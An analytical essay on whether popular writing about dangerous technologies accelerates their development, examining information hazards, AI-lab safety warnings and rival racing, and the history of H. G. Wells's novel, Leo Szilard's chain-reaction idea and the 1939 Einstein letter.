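# Whether popular writing about a dangerous technology changes how soon it is built or used

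## The claim and how it can be tested

Novelists, journalists, film-makers and scientists have written for the general public about nuclear weapons, germ warfare and artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes years before anyone could build what they described. Popular writing here means fiction, journalism, books, films, essays and open letters intended for readers outside the technical field. Many of these writers meant to warn people, but there is an old worry that such writing can also bring the danger closer, by giving a capable reader the idea or by leading a government to decide that it should build the technology first. The usual example is H. G. Wells, whose novel about atomic bombs is said to have set the physicist Leo Szilard thinking about the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Other people believe popular writing has had the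 opposite effect, frightening the public so much that governments held back.

Anyone who warns that a machine could ruin a country also tells readers that it would be powerful, and some readers want power. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and instead offered it to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other firms that would use it to find and patch flaws. The announcement was read both by people who have to repair the software and by people who want to overtake Anthropic. Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*,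 Ding (2026) uses that remark as the starting point for an economic model of the problem.

By the autumn, critics were saying much the same about warnings of human extinction in general. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they imply that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), in the business magazine Fortune, made a similar point. These are interpretations of what a warning implies. They don't establish its effect, since a company could raise money despite its warnings rather than because of them.

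Scientists were attracting notice in this way before nuclear physics had any practical applications. Early in the twentieth century, when the science was barely a year old, the chemist Frederick Soddy spoke of a "lever" that might destroy the Earth, and his research partner Ernest Rutherford reportedly joked that some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe. *The fear of a nuclear fire that would consume Earth* (2023) treats such remarks as baseless conjecture, close to bragging, that helped draw attention to a new field.

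People who argue about this question tend to confuse two outcomes, acceleration and use. Acceleration means that a technology arrives earlier than it would have without the text. Use, which includes misuse, is what people do with a technology that already exists or was coming anyway. A newspaper story about a poison sold in every hardware shop might prompt a murder without speeding up the development of any technology. A film might make presidents reluctant to fire their missiles while factories keep making them.

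### From a text to an act

A text affects a technology only if somebody acts because of it. It might give an idea to a person able to pursue it, attract money or recruits to a field, convince a state or a company that a rival is ahead, or turn opinion against building or using the technology.

Most of the vocabulary for describing how ideas are passed on comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogued the ways true information can do harm. The harm can come from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, or from a general idea. A suitably prepared developer who hears that fission could make a bomb may be able to work out the details without further help. An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public.

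Bostrom argues that attention matters even when an idea is already in print, because an adversary faces "a vast search task". There are countless ways of doing harm, and nobody can investigate them all. If officials and journalists talk constantly about defending against viruses and seldom about explosives or chemicals, an adversary can infer that the experts consider viruses the more promising weapon, and can set most of the other candidates aside without researching them. The better the defenders are at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their public discussion becomes to an adversary. Secrecy can also attract attention. Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir that Bostrom considers rather dull, made it a bestseller, and an adversary who notices that something is being concealed may likewise conclude that the secret is worth having.

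The argument assumes an adversary who lacks a good list of options and trusts the defenders' judgement. Such adversaries may exist. *Hashmarks* (2023), a proposal for testing AI models on dangerous knowledge without publishing the answers, quotes the al-Qaeda memo that credits "the enemy" with drawing the group's attention to biological weapons. But much depends on what the adversary can do. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a large state, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. They add that sophisticated adversaries will probably think of an easy idea themselves, so publishing it does little harm. If the possible misusers are numerous and unskilled, many of them might never have thought of the idea without reading it.

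Bostrom describes a mechanism for these harms but does not estimate how common or serious they are. The paper also covers only true information, so it applies awkwardly to novels. A novel's plot is false, but its central idea may be sound, and an engineer could use that idea. Bostrom does allow that a vivid description can stir a reader when dry prose would not, which is perhaps the closest the paper comes to discussing fiction.

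A warning about a technology can attract money and recruits to it even if the warning teaches no one a new idea. During early campaigns for political and financial support for synthetic biology (the attempt to make living things easier to engineer), the engineer Drew Endy, a founder of the field, stressed that society would probably be unable to control who got the tools. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* reports that Endy and others pointed to harmful uses of the technology they were promoting. A funder who believed them had reason both to worry about the field and to pay for it.

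Writing can provoke rivalry with even less technical content. A government may start a programme because it believes an opponent has one, and an opponent that had none may then start one in response. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it might feel compelled to if the story of an AI race takes hold.

Frightening writing can also have the effect its writer intended. The historian Spencer Weart, who has written at length about nuclear fear, told Slate in *What Good Is Fear?* (2017) that many people believe frightening the public is dangerous and counterproductive, but he doubted that nuclear history supports this belief. A test that counts only the engineers and generals whom a text excited will miss the voters and officials whom it put off.

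### The parts of a message

What readers do depends partly on which part of a message they take in. For example, a writer might claim that engineers could build a thinking machine within ten years (a capability claim), that the machine might kill millions (a danger claim), and that a hostile country has already started building one (a rivalry claim), and then urge readers to demand an international ban (the request). The writer could instead call for a crash programme to build the machine without changing the rest of the article.

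In his 2023 essay *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described how a warning about AI can backfire. To worry a friend about the dangers of AI, you first have to convince them that it could be powerful. The power is easier to understand than the danger, so the friend may accept only that part and try to make sure that the right people build powerful AI first. Karnofsky calls this choosing the "competition" frame (who will get there first?) over the "caution" frame (could everyone lose?), and expects people in and around governments to be especially prone to it.

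Putting the danger first may not help much, since "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important". Karnofsky suggests warning more specifically that an AI could turn on the people who built it. Readers who believe that have less reason to hurry than those who have heard only that AI is a threat, because winning the race would not keep them safe.

A capability claim can matter by itself. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing AI for dangerous abilities, repeats a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it could be built. A ban may also imply a capability claim. According to Lewis and colleagues, when the Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, they revealed that they thought such weapons useful, which inspired the Japanese programme. But a treaty is not popular writing, and their paper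 makes this claim in half a sentence. It names no Japanese official who read the protocol and gives no reason to think that Japan would otherwise have avoided biological weapons.

### Reader, act and counterfactual

Those gaps suggest that a convincing case needs three things. The first is evidence that the text reached a named person, or at least an identifiable office. The second is evidence that this reader acted because of it, for example by ordering an experiment or changing a budget. The third, which many good stories lack even when they have the first two, is a counterfactual, meaning an account of what would have happened if the text had not appeared.

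An illustration with invented numbers shows why the counterfactual matters so much. Suppose that a magazine article describes a possible weapon. The chance that a capable reader takes the idea up is 0.1. Doing so saves 12 months of development. The chance that nothing else would have prompted that reader is 0.3. The expected acceleration is then

0.1 × 12 × 0.3 = 0.36 months,

or about eleven days. That figure is an average over very different outcomes: in 97 cases out of 100 the article changes nothing, and in the other three the weapon arrives a year early. If the idea was in the air, so that the last chance was 0.02, the answer falls to 0.024 months, which is less than a day.

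The probabilities are also linked. A reader with the training to act on a magazine article would often have seen the idea in a technical journal soon afterwards, so evidence that raises the 0.1 may lower the 0.3. For misuse, the calculation has to use the increase in the probability of an attack instead of the months saved.

The test is hard to pass even for recent events such as Anthropic's announcement. Altman discussed the announcement in an interview, so it has at least one known reader. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI expanded its own scheme for giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, which could be the resulting act. But that scheme had been running since February, two months before the announcement, and giving more defenders access is not the same as speeding up research. Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's disclosure altered OpenAI's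 release schedule, and recommends comparing the date of any response with the company's earlier plans. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics comes closer to passing the test, because the company reports that it began the work within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI has therefore identified both the act and what prompted it, although the prompt was a rumour rather than popular writing.

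### Readers who pull in opposite directions

One text can pass the test in two opposite ways, by prompting misuse of a technology and by prompting defences against it. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) gives the example of voice cloning, in which a computer imitates a person's voice. The paper advises researchers to be very careful about describing criminal uses to the press, since fraudsters may not have realised what the technology offers. It also concedes that public concern may be needed to make technology platforms work on detecting cloned voices.

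Suppose the invented magazine article also had a 0.05 chance of causing an eight-month delay that nothing else would have caused. The expected delay is 0.4 months, slightly more than the 0.36 months of expected acceleration, so the article's net expected effect is to delay the weapon.

Ding's model works through a similar conflict. A laboratory has verified evidence of a hazard and can publish it or keep quiet. If it publishes, defenders take precautions. A rival laboratory also learns that the hazard is real, which makes rushing riskier, and that the first laboratory has probably made progress, which makes catching up more valuable. In Ding's numerical example, the rival's expected return from speeding up is −1.4 before any news and would rise to +1 if the rival saw a dangerous finding picked at random. Even a completely accurate warning can therefore prompt a rival to speed up.

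Whether warnings reduce the risk overall then depends on what the sender gains from speaking. If the only reward is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt the sender too, voluntary warnings reduce the risk overall, because a laboratory that expected to provoke more danger than it prevented would stay silent. Outside rewards, which Ding says include publicity, remove that guarantee. With a moderate outside reward in the example, the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings, but the chance of an accident still falls by 0.024 percentage points. With a larger reward, the rival always speeds up and the chance rises by 0.077 points. The complaint about marketing therefore has some substance, at least in theory, because a sender who gains from the attention has less reason to stay quiet when speaking does harm. These figures are calculated from assumed values. The model also leaves out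 direct boasting, whereas Anthropic published a summary of its AI model's test results alongside the warning.

### Why the surviving evidence misleads

People remember the texts that seem to have mattered. For every novel that a famous physicist mentioned in later life, there may be hundreds with equally alarming inventions that no physicist read, or that one read and forgot. Nobody collects those books, and without them it is impossible to say how often a frightening book affects the development of a technology. A scientist looking back over several years of reading, conversation and failed experiments can also easily credit one striking book, because that makes a better story than a slow accumulation of hints, and later writers repeat that story.

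Other cases never reach the public record. Karnofsky says that something like the story of the converted friend has happened in "multiple significant instances", but that it would be wrong to give specific examples. That may be true, but an outsider cannot check who the reader was, what they did, or what would have happened otherwise. Weapons programmes stay secret for even longer. Restraint also leaves less evidence than construction, since an official who quietly drops a proposal after reading a novel leaves no test site behind and probably writes no memoir about it.

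Published warnings are also a skewed sample. In Ding's example, with the moderate reward, 18 per cent of the more advanced laboratories that find a hazard report it, against 28 per cent of the others, because the advanced ones have more to lose if a rival is alerted. Ding therefore suggests checking public warnings against confidential logs of every evaluation, held by an outside overseer. No such log exists for the older cases. The closest substitutes are letters, diaries and budgets from before the outcome, which deserve more weight than anything a participant wrote after the outcome was known.

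## H. G. Wells's novel and Leo Szilard's chain reaction

The belief that H. G. Wells inspired the atomic bomb rests mainly on what Leo Szilard said and wrote around 1960, almost thirty years after he read the novel. Szilard was a very good storyteller, so his account calls for some care. But he also kept his papers, and a 1934 letter and several patent records make it possible to check parts of his account.

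### What Wells described

*The World Set Free* (Wells, 1914) describes a world war in which aeroplanes destroy the great cities with "atomic bombs", after which a conference sets up a world government. Wells dedicated the novel to *The Interpretation of Radium*, a popular science book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and acknowledged that the story "owes long passages" to the eleventh chapter of Soddy's book. Soddy had developed the material in lectures at the University of Glasgow in 1908. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Listening to the Dolphins*, Wells dropped his other projects as soon as he read Soddy's book, so the novel was itself a response to popular writing.

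Wells took from Soddy the idea that radioactive elements such as uranium and thorium contain enormous energy but release it far too slowly for anyone to use. The Nuclear Museum's *H.G. Wells, “The World Set Free”* reprints a scene in which a lecturer imagines speeding up the release, so that a man could carry enough energy in his hand to light a city for a year. In the novel, a scientist called Holsten finds out how to do this in 1933. The war doesn't begin until 1956, and Wells later explained that he had delayed it partly to give the chemist time to get on with the work.

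Wells's atomic bomb is a black ball two feet across, containing an invented element called Carolinum. An airman arms it by biting a small stud, then heaves it over the side of the aeroplane, and it goes on exploding for weeks. *Between science and science fiction* (Korenič Tratnik, 2026) quotes the description of "a blazing continuing explosion" whose power halves every seventeen days. After 34 days the crater would still be burning at a quarter of its original strength, whereas a real atomic bomb releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second. Wells did foresee that the bombs would scatter radioactive material over the ground.

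Wells gave no method that anyone could use. Physicists did not discover the neutron, which a real atomic bomb depends on, until 1932. A reader in 1914 would have learned that a novelist thought such a weapon possible. They could have learned much the same from George Griffith's *The Lord of Labour* (1911), which has explosives made of radium and helium.

### How a chain reaction works

A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus at the centre of an atom does not repel it and it can get inside. If the nucleus then breaks up and throws out more neutrons, those may enter other nuclei and break them up too. If each break-up causes, on average, fewer than one other, the reaction dies out. At exactly one it continues at a steady rate, as in a power station, and above one it grows.

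If each split nucleus causes an average of two more to split, the number splitting doubles at each step. After 80 doublings it is 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb each doubling takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second. A small lump of uranium cannot sustain the reaction because too many neutrons escape through its surface. The smallest amount that can sustain it is called the critical mass.

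Carolinum, the fictional element in Wells's atomic bombs, weakens steadily from the moment it ignites, while a chain reaction starts from almost nothing and multiplies. Szilard therefore could not have taken the idea of a chain reaction from the novel, although the novel could have given him a reason to look for one.

### Berlin and London, 1932–34

Szilard knew Wells's work before he read *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. According to an extract on LibraryAware from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, he read Wells's political tract *The Open Conspiracy* in 1928. Korenič Tratnik adds that Szilard met Wells in London the following year to discuss publishing rights.

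In *Reminiscences*, a posthumous memoir transcribed from taped interviews, Szilard (1968) said that Wells's novel made a very great impression on him but that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". It did not start him wondering whether such things could happen, and he had not yet worked in nuclear physics. In *England 1933*, a draft he wrote in 1960, he likewise said it had not occurred to him that he was reading a prophecy that might come true. Both accounts differ from the popular version of the story, repeated by the Nuclear Museum, in which the novel "triggered a fascination with atomic energy".

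Szilard also recalled a 1932 conversation with Otto Mandl, a timber merchant who had acquired the German rights to Wells's books. Mandl told him that mankind could escape endless war only through some heroic enterprise, such as leaving the Earth. Szilard replied that if he ever came to agree, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could power the journey. He was speaking hypothetically, but he evidently did not think of atomic energy as pure fantasy.

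Szilard left Germany in 1933, soon after Hitler took power, and moved to London, where he helped other refugee scholars find posts and considered switching to biology. On 11 September, Ernest Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard read a report of the speech and was still thinking about it as he walked through London. He recalled stopping at a red light on Southampton Row and realising, as he crossed, that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction if there was enough of it.

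By Szilard's own account, his idea was prompted by a news report of an eminent physicist saying it could not be done. Historians disagree about which report he read. Hargittai (2023) says it was in *The Times*, while a piece in *The New York Review of Books* suggests that the journal *Nature* is more likely. *Nature* printed its summary on 16 September, so if Szilard read it there, the traffic-light scene that Rhodes dates to 12 September happened at least four days later.

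Rhodes's version also introduces the bomb earlier than the taped interview does. As quoted on Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, it has Szilard thinking at the kerb that he might "construct atomic bombs". Those words match the 1960 draft. The rest of the quotation uses the wording of the interview, in which Szilard mentions only a chain reaction at this point. Szilard may have had Wells's war in mind as he crossed the road, as the combined passage suggests, but only one of his two accounts supports this.

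The best evidence from the time is a letter in Szilard's correspondence with the British General Electric Company (1934). On 17 March 1934, six months after Rutherford's speech, Szilard sent the industrialist Sir Hugo Hirst some pages of the novel to read on holiday in Cannes. He recommended three paragraphs and called the other parts of the book "rather boring". "Of course, all this is moonshine", he wrote, borrowing Rutherford's word, but he added that he had reason to believe the writers' forecast of the industrial uses of the new physics might prove more accurate than the scientists'.

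By early 1934 Szilard had connected Wells with his own work. The letter does not show whether the novel helped him reach the idea or whether he remembered it afterwards as a good way to explain the idea to a businessman. He was looking for backing, and the letter is about energy for industry and does not mention weapons. The pages do not seem to have persuaded Hirst's company. That July its research laboratories turned down a related application of Szilard's, for making radioactive substances by bombarding elements with neutrons, saying that it contained nothing new and would have no practical value. When he objected, they apologised for crediting one of the discoveries to the wrong scientists but did not change their decision.

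### The secret patent

Szilard had begun filing patent applications on his nuclear ideas a few days before he wrote to Hirst. The discovery in Paris that scientists could make ordinary elements radioactive had convinced him the tools for finding a chain reaction now existed. He separated out the part about the chain reaction and offered it to the government, which under British law was the only way to keep a patent secret. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office refused it in October 1935 and the Admiralty, which ran the navy, accepted it the following February. The patent stayed secret until 1949.

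Szilard gave the novel the most credit when he explained why he did not want the patent published. He knew what a chain reaction would mean, he said, "and I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells". In a 1957 letter, which the editors of his memoir print in a note, he did not mention Wells and gave a plainer reason, that a working chain reaction could set off violent explosions. The two explanations are compatible, but Szilard had worked out that the reaction could explode, so he did not strictly need the novel to know it was dangerous.

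Szilard certainly feared a weapon at the time. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, quotes his warning to the British government of "explosive bodies" many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. In 1935 he told a professor that scientists in the field would need something like a conspiracy to control the results. He may have been echoing *The Open Conspiracy*, in which Wells had called for science-minded people to collude in public, or he may have chosen the word simply because he enjoyed plotting.

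Wellerstein, who has studied the patent closely, thinks historians have made too much of it. Szilard claimed, in effect, that a chain reaction would follow if some element gave off more neutrons than it took in, but nobody knew of such an element. One of his examples needs a particle that no one had observed, made of two neutrons stuck together. A carbon atom absorbs the pair and gives off a single neutron, then a beryllium atom absorbs that neutron and gives off another pair. Each round leads to only one more, so the reaction would never multiply. Wellerstein calculates that a round would release about 3.3 million electronvolts, compared with roughly 200 million from splitting one uranium nucleus. Szilard also suggested a reaction that would multiply, in which beryllium turns one neutron into two, but it uses up energy instead of releasing it.

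Wellerstein concludes that Szilard's patent was definitely not for a bomb and not really for a reactor either. Gene Dannen, who has researched Szilard's career, objected in the comments below the article. According to Dannen, Szilard named three candidate elements, including uranium, which was correct. He was wrong about beryllium because other physicists had published incorrect masses. Szilard also wrote that above a certain critical thickness "I can produce an explosion", which Dannen reads as describing a bomb. Wellerstein replied that the mention of uranium was a coincidence, since Szilard chose it because it emits alpha particles and did not know that it could split.

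Wellerstein seems to have the stronger argument on the physics. But Dannen's quotation helps explain the secrecy, because it means that Szilard was thinking about explosions when he wrote the patent and did not add them to the story after Hiroshima.

The secrecy had little effect in either direction. Only the patent document was secret, and Szilard kept describing the idea in person to anyone who might help, including the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett and the chemist Chaim Weizmann. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein suggests that Szilard filed a secret patent largely to get the attention of British officials, hoping they would pay for research. They did not, which Wellerstein finds unsurprising because "the 'unknowns' were bigger than the 'knowns'" and the patent assumed a reaction that nobody had found.

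### An experiment that nobody paid for

The idea might have brought the bomb forward by years if Szilard had found the money to test it. He wanted to check each of the 92 elements for signs of a chain reaction, and he asked Weizmann for £2,000 to build the apparatus and hire somebody to run the tests. Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though perhaps he would in Russia.

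A full search would have included uranium. Dannen believes that Szilard would then have found the neutrons uranium gives off when it splits, because he was looking for neutrons. That could have happened about four years before anyone found them. Wellerstein is more doubtful, because Szilard was better at ideas than at experiments, and even Enrico Fermi, one of the best experimenters alive, had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 without realizing that it was splitting.

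Wellerstein adds that Szilard started with an element far from uranium. The interview gives it as iridium, element 77, but this looks like a slip for indium, element 49. Szilard's recollections and the editors' notes to them have indium, which he studied at Rochester, New York, in 1938. The correction strengthens Wellerstein's point, since indium is 43 places from uranium in the periodic table and iridium is only 15.

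### The news of fission

After the Rochester experiments showed that indium was no use either, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium, which is now called fission. Szilard heard about it in January from his friend Eugene Wigner at Princeton and saw at once that the fragments ought to give off neutrons. He later said that everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me". On 26 January he telegraphed the Admiralty to cancel his letter.

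Szilard was in his sixties when he recorded these memories, and some of them are wrong. In the 1960 draft he dated the novel to 1933 instead of 1914, although he gave the right date in the interviews and in his letter to Hirst. In the interviews he placed Brissago, where Wells's world government meets, in Italy rather than Switzerland. He also said that Wells had put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, "the year in which it actually occurred", but it occurred in 1934, so Wells's prediction was less accurate than Szilard made it seem. None of these errors affects his main claim, that the novel impressed him but did not give him the idea. He had little reason to invent that, since the opposite would have made a better story.

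Wellerstein agrees that Szilard's years of thinking were useful in 1939. Other physicists had to catch up with the idea of a chain reaction, while Szilard, whom Wellerstein calls "uniquely ready", could quickly sort his good ideas from his bad ones. He also had some equipment ready. In the summer of 1934, working with T. A. Chalmers at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, he had found that radium makes beryllium give off slow neutrons, which he could now tell apart from any fast neutrons released by splitting uranium. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from England. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn saw the fast neutrons in a single afternoon at Columbia University in New York.

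Other physicists were already pursuing the same idea, however. Fermi, also at Columbia, had thought of a chain reaction independently, and his experiment worked once he borrowed Szilard's neutron source. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot and two colleagues found the neutrons without Szilard's help and published on 18 March, four weeks before the Columbia papers. If Szilard had never read Wells, or had gone into biology after all, Fermi might have needed longer, but physicists everywhere would still have learned the result from Joliot on 18 March.

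### What the novel changed

The evidence suggests that Wells did not make the discovery of fission happen sooner. Hahn and Strassmann found it without him, and Joliot's group showed that the next step did not depend on Szilard. Korenič Tratnik makes a much stronger claim, that Szilard went straight from his idea at the traffic light to a patent on nuclear fission, and that his work led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. But Szilard could not have patented fission more than four years before anyone discovered it.

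The novel is more likely to have affected Szilard's caution. He named it as his reason for secrecy, and he recalled it in the month when he began pressing other physicists to keep quiet about uranium, a campaign that led to Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt that August. Even here, its influence may have been modest. In 1930 Szilard moved all his money to Switzerland because of a single speech by a German banker, and in early 1933 he was living in Berlin with two suitcases packed. Someone so alert to danger would probably have worried about a chain reaction whatever he had read. Wells gave him a detailed picture of the danger about a year before he had any physics to go with it.

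## The warning to Roosevelt in 1939

Albert Einstein's letter to President Franklin Roosevelt of 2 August 1939, which Szilard drafted, was private advocacy rather than popular writing. It is still the standard example of a warning that led people to build what it warned about, and people who worry about warnings usually have it in mind. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, gives the usual account, that the letter "precipitated the launch of the Manhattan Project". The FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011) likewise describes the project as growing out of the action Roosevelt ordered when he learned of the letter's contents.

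Earlier that year, Szilard had tried to persuade physicists to stop publishing about neutrons from uranium, and he nearly succeeded. The failure of that campaign probably did more to start nuclear programmes than the letter to Roosevelt did.

### Two ideas of caution

In January 1939, when Szilard realised that splitting uranium might release neutrons, he wanted to warn the two people most likely to have the same thought, Fermi in New York and Joliot in Paris. But he spent a week or more in bed with a fever, and by the time he recovered, Fermi had already talked about a chain reaction at a private meeting in Washington. In his *Reminiscences*, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled asking Isidor Rabi, Fermi's colleague at Columbia, to tell Fermi to keep the matter secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said a chain reaction was only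 a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an effect that nobody had shown to exist, and Szilard by assuming it was real and wanting to take precautions. By one account, Fermi even made a rough calculation of the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would leave in Manhattan, but he didn't expect such an explosion to happen.

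On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might have to hold back results of this kind, and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot too, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and on 18 March they announced in *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

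Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split nucleus releases. Many neutrons are lost without splitting anything, so a chain reaction requires that number to be well above one. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent are lost. If each split releases two neutrons, only 0.8 on average go on to split another nucleus, and the reaction dies out. If each releases 3.5, the figure is 1.4 and the reaction grows. The Columbia physicists had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

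Szilard and his friends spent the next few weeks recruiting. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who was close to one of Joliot's collaborators, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised British support, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, which printed nearly all important American physics, knew of the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could hide such results from military experts, but he went along with it. Weart, who reconstructed the campaign from the physicists' papers, judges that it came "within an inch of success".

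The French turned down the secrecy pact in early April. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he needed publications to raise money for nuclear power, which his team thought was much closer than a bomb. The team also doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.

But in their first cable the French gave a piece of popular journalism as their reason. On 24 February Science Service, which supplied science stories to American newspapers, had publicised an experiment in Washington on neutrons from uranium, so the French considered the plan reasonable but too late. Szilard answered that the Washington neutrons were a harmless side effect, appearing some seconds after the nucleus split, and that the Washington group had promised to cooperate. Joliot cabled back that he was in favour of publishing.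 The news release may have hastened matters a little, but the French had many other reasons to refuse, and perhaps they gave this one because it was the easiest to put in a cable.

George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, also decided to publish. Szilard later learned that Rabi had influenced the decision. Rabi had found out that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that they had leaked, but Szilard had shared them with that physicist under a promise of secrecy.

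### A number in *Nature*

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate that each split nucleus releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, G. P. Thomson decided to warn the government and begin experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Weart thinks the news may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April, a week after the French paper, and the War Office started a secret project immediately afterwards.

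Katja Grace reached much the same conclusion in a 2015 report on Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary, *New report*, Joliot's publication caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. "Weapons programmes" is a little strong for the spring of 1939, when nobody had a workable design for a bomb. Weart writes more cautiously of official research into nuclear energy.

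The French paper comes much closer to passing the test for acceleration than Wells's novel does, because named physicists read it and wrote to their governments as a result. But it was a technical paper with a measured result, and its readers understood what the number implied. A novelist or a reporter could have told them that uranium might explode without giving them any better reason to believe it. The idea of a chain reaction was also no longer rare. Ord points out that once they knew about fission, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it independently within about a week.

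If the Paris group had not published, the number would have stayed out of print for a while, because only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment at the time and it had been prepared to wait. The delay probably would have been short, since German and Soviet physicists also knew about fission and could have made the measurement themselves.

### Writing to the President

In July Szilard worked out that graphite might make a chain reaction possible in ordinary uranium. Slow neutrons are better at splitting uranium, and graphite would slow them down. He and Eugene Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy up the uranium in the Belgian Congo. Szilard remembered that Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so they drove out to see him on Long Island, where he was spending the summer. Einstein had never heard of a nuclear chain reaction, but he quickly saw the implications.

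The first plan was for Einstein to write to a Belgian minister. That changed after an acquaintance put Szilard in touch with Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for the New Deal. Sachs offered to deliver a letter to President Roosevelt personally. Szilard didn't know how long a letter the President would read, so he drafted a short version and a long one, and Einstein signed the long one.

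In the letter, which *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) reproduces, Einstein thought it "almost certain" that physicists could achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the immediate future. He thought a bomb was conceivable, "though much less certain". He wrote that one carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but that such bombs might be too heavy to transport by air.

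Einstein raised the prospect of German rivalry only indirectly. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and he suggested this might be because the son of a senior German official was attached to an institute in Berlin where scientists were repeating some of the American work. He did not claim that Germany was building a bomb. He also did not discuss what might happen to the world if America built one, so the letter fits Karnofsky's "competition" frame almost exactly.

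Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore, and help speed up the experiments using money from private donors and perhaps equipment from industrial laboratories. Posner describes the letter as encouraging the government to develop a nuclear weapons programme, which is much more than Einstein asked for.

### Six thousand dollars

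Sachs did not deliver the letter until 11 October, ten weeks after it was dated, because war had broken out in Europe and the President was busy. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Sachs read the letter to Roosevelt and added comments stressing the danger of such research in German hands. Roosevelt therefore heard a stronger claim about rivalry with Germany than the one Einstein had signed. He told his military adviser, "This requires action", and set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards.

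The committee met on 21 October. Szilard had planned to ask only for the government's blessing, which would help him raise money from foundations, but someone brought up funding. He said he needed about $2,000 for graphite and that further experiments might bring the total to $6,000. The army's representative, Colonel Adamson, replied that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner politely suggested that, in that case, the army's budget could perhaps be cut, and Adamson told them they could have the $2,000.

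In November the committee recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments, but by the beginning of February Szilard had still heard nothing from Washington. He later wrote that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940 nobody in the United States did any experiments on whether natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction.

Szilard responded by threatening to publish. He wrote a paper on how to set up a chain reaction with uranium and graphite, asked the *Physical Review* to hold it back, and had Einstein warn Washington that it would appear unless somebody intervened. The previous spring, Szilard had begged others not to publish. In his new letter, dated 7 March 1940, Einstein also strengthened the claim of rivalry with Germany by reporting that the German government had taken over a second institute and was conducting uranium research there in great secrecy.

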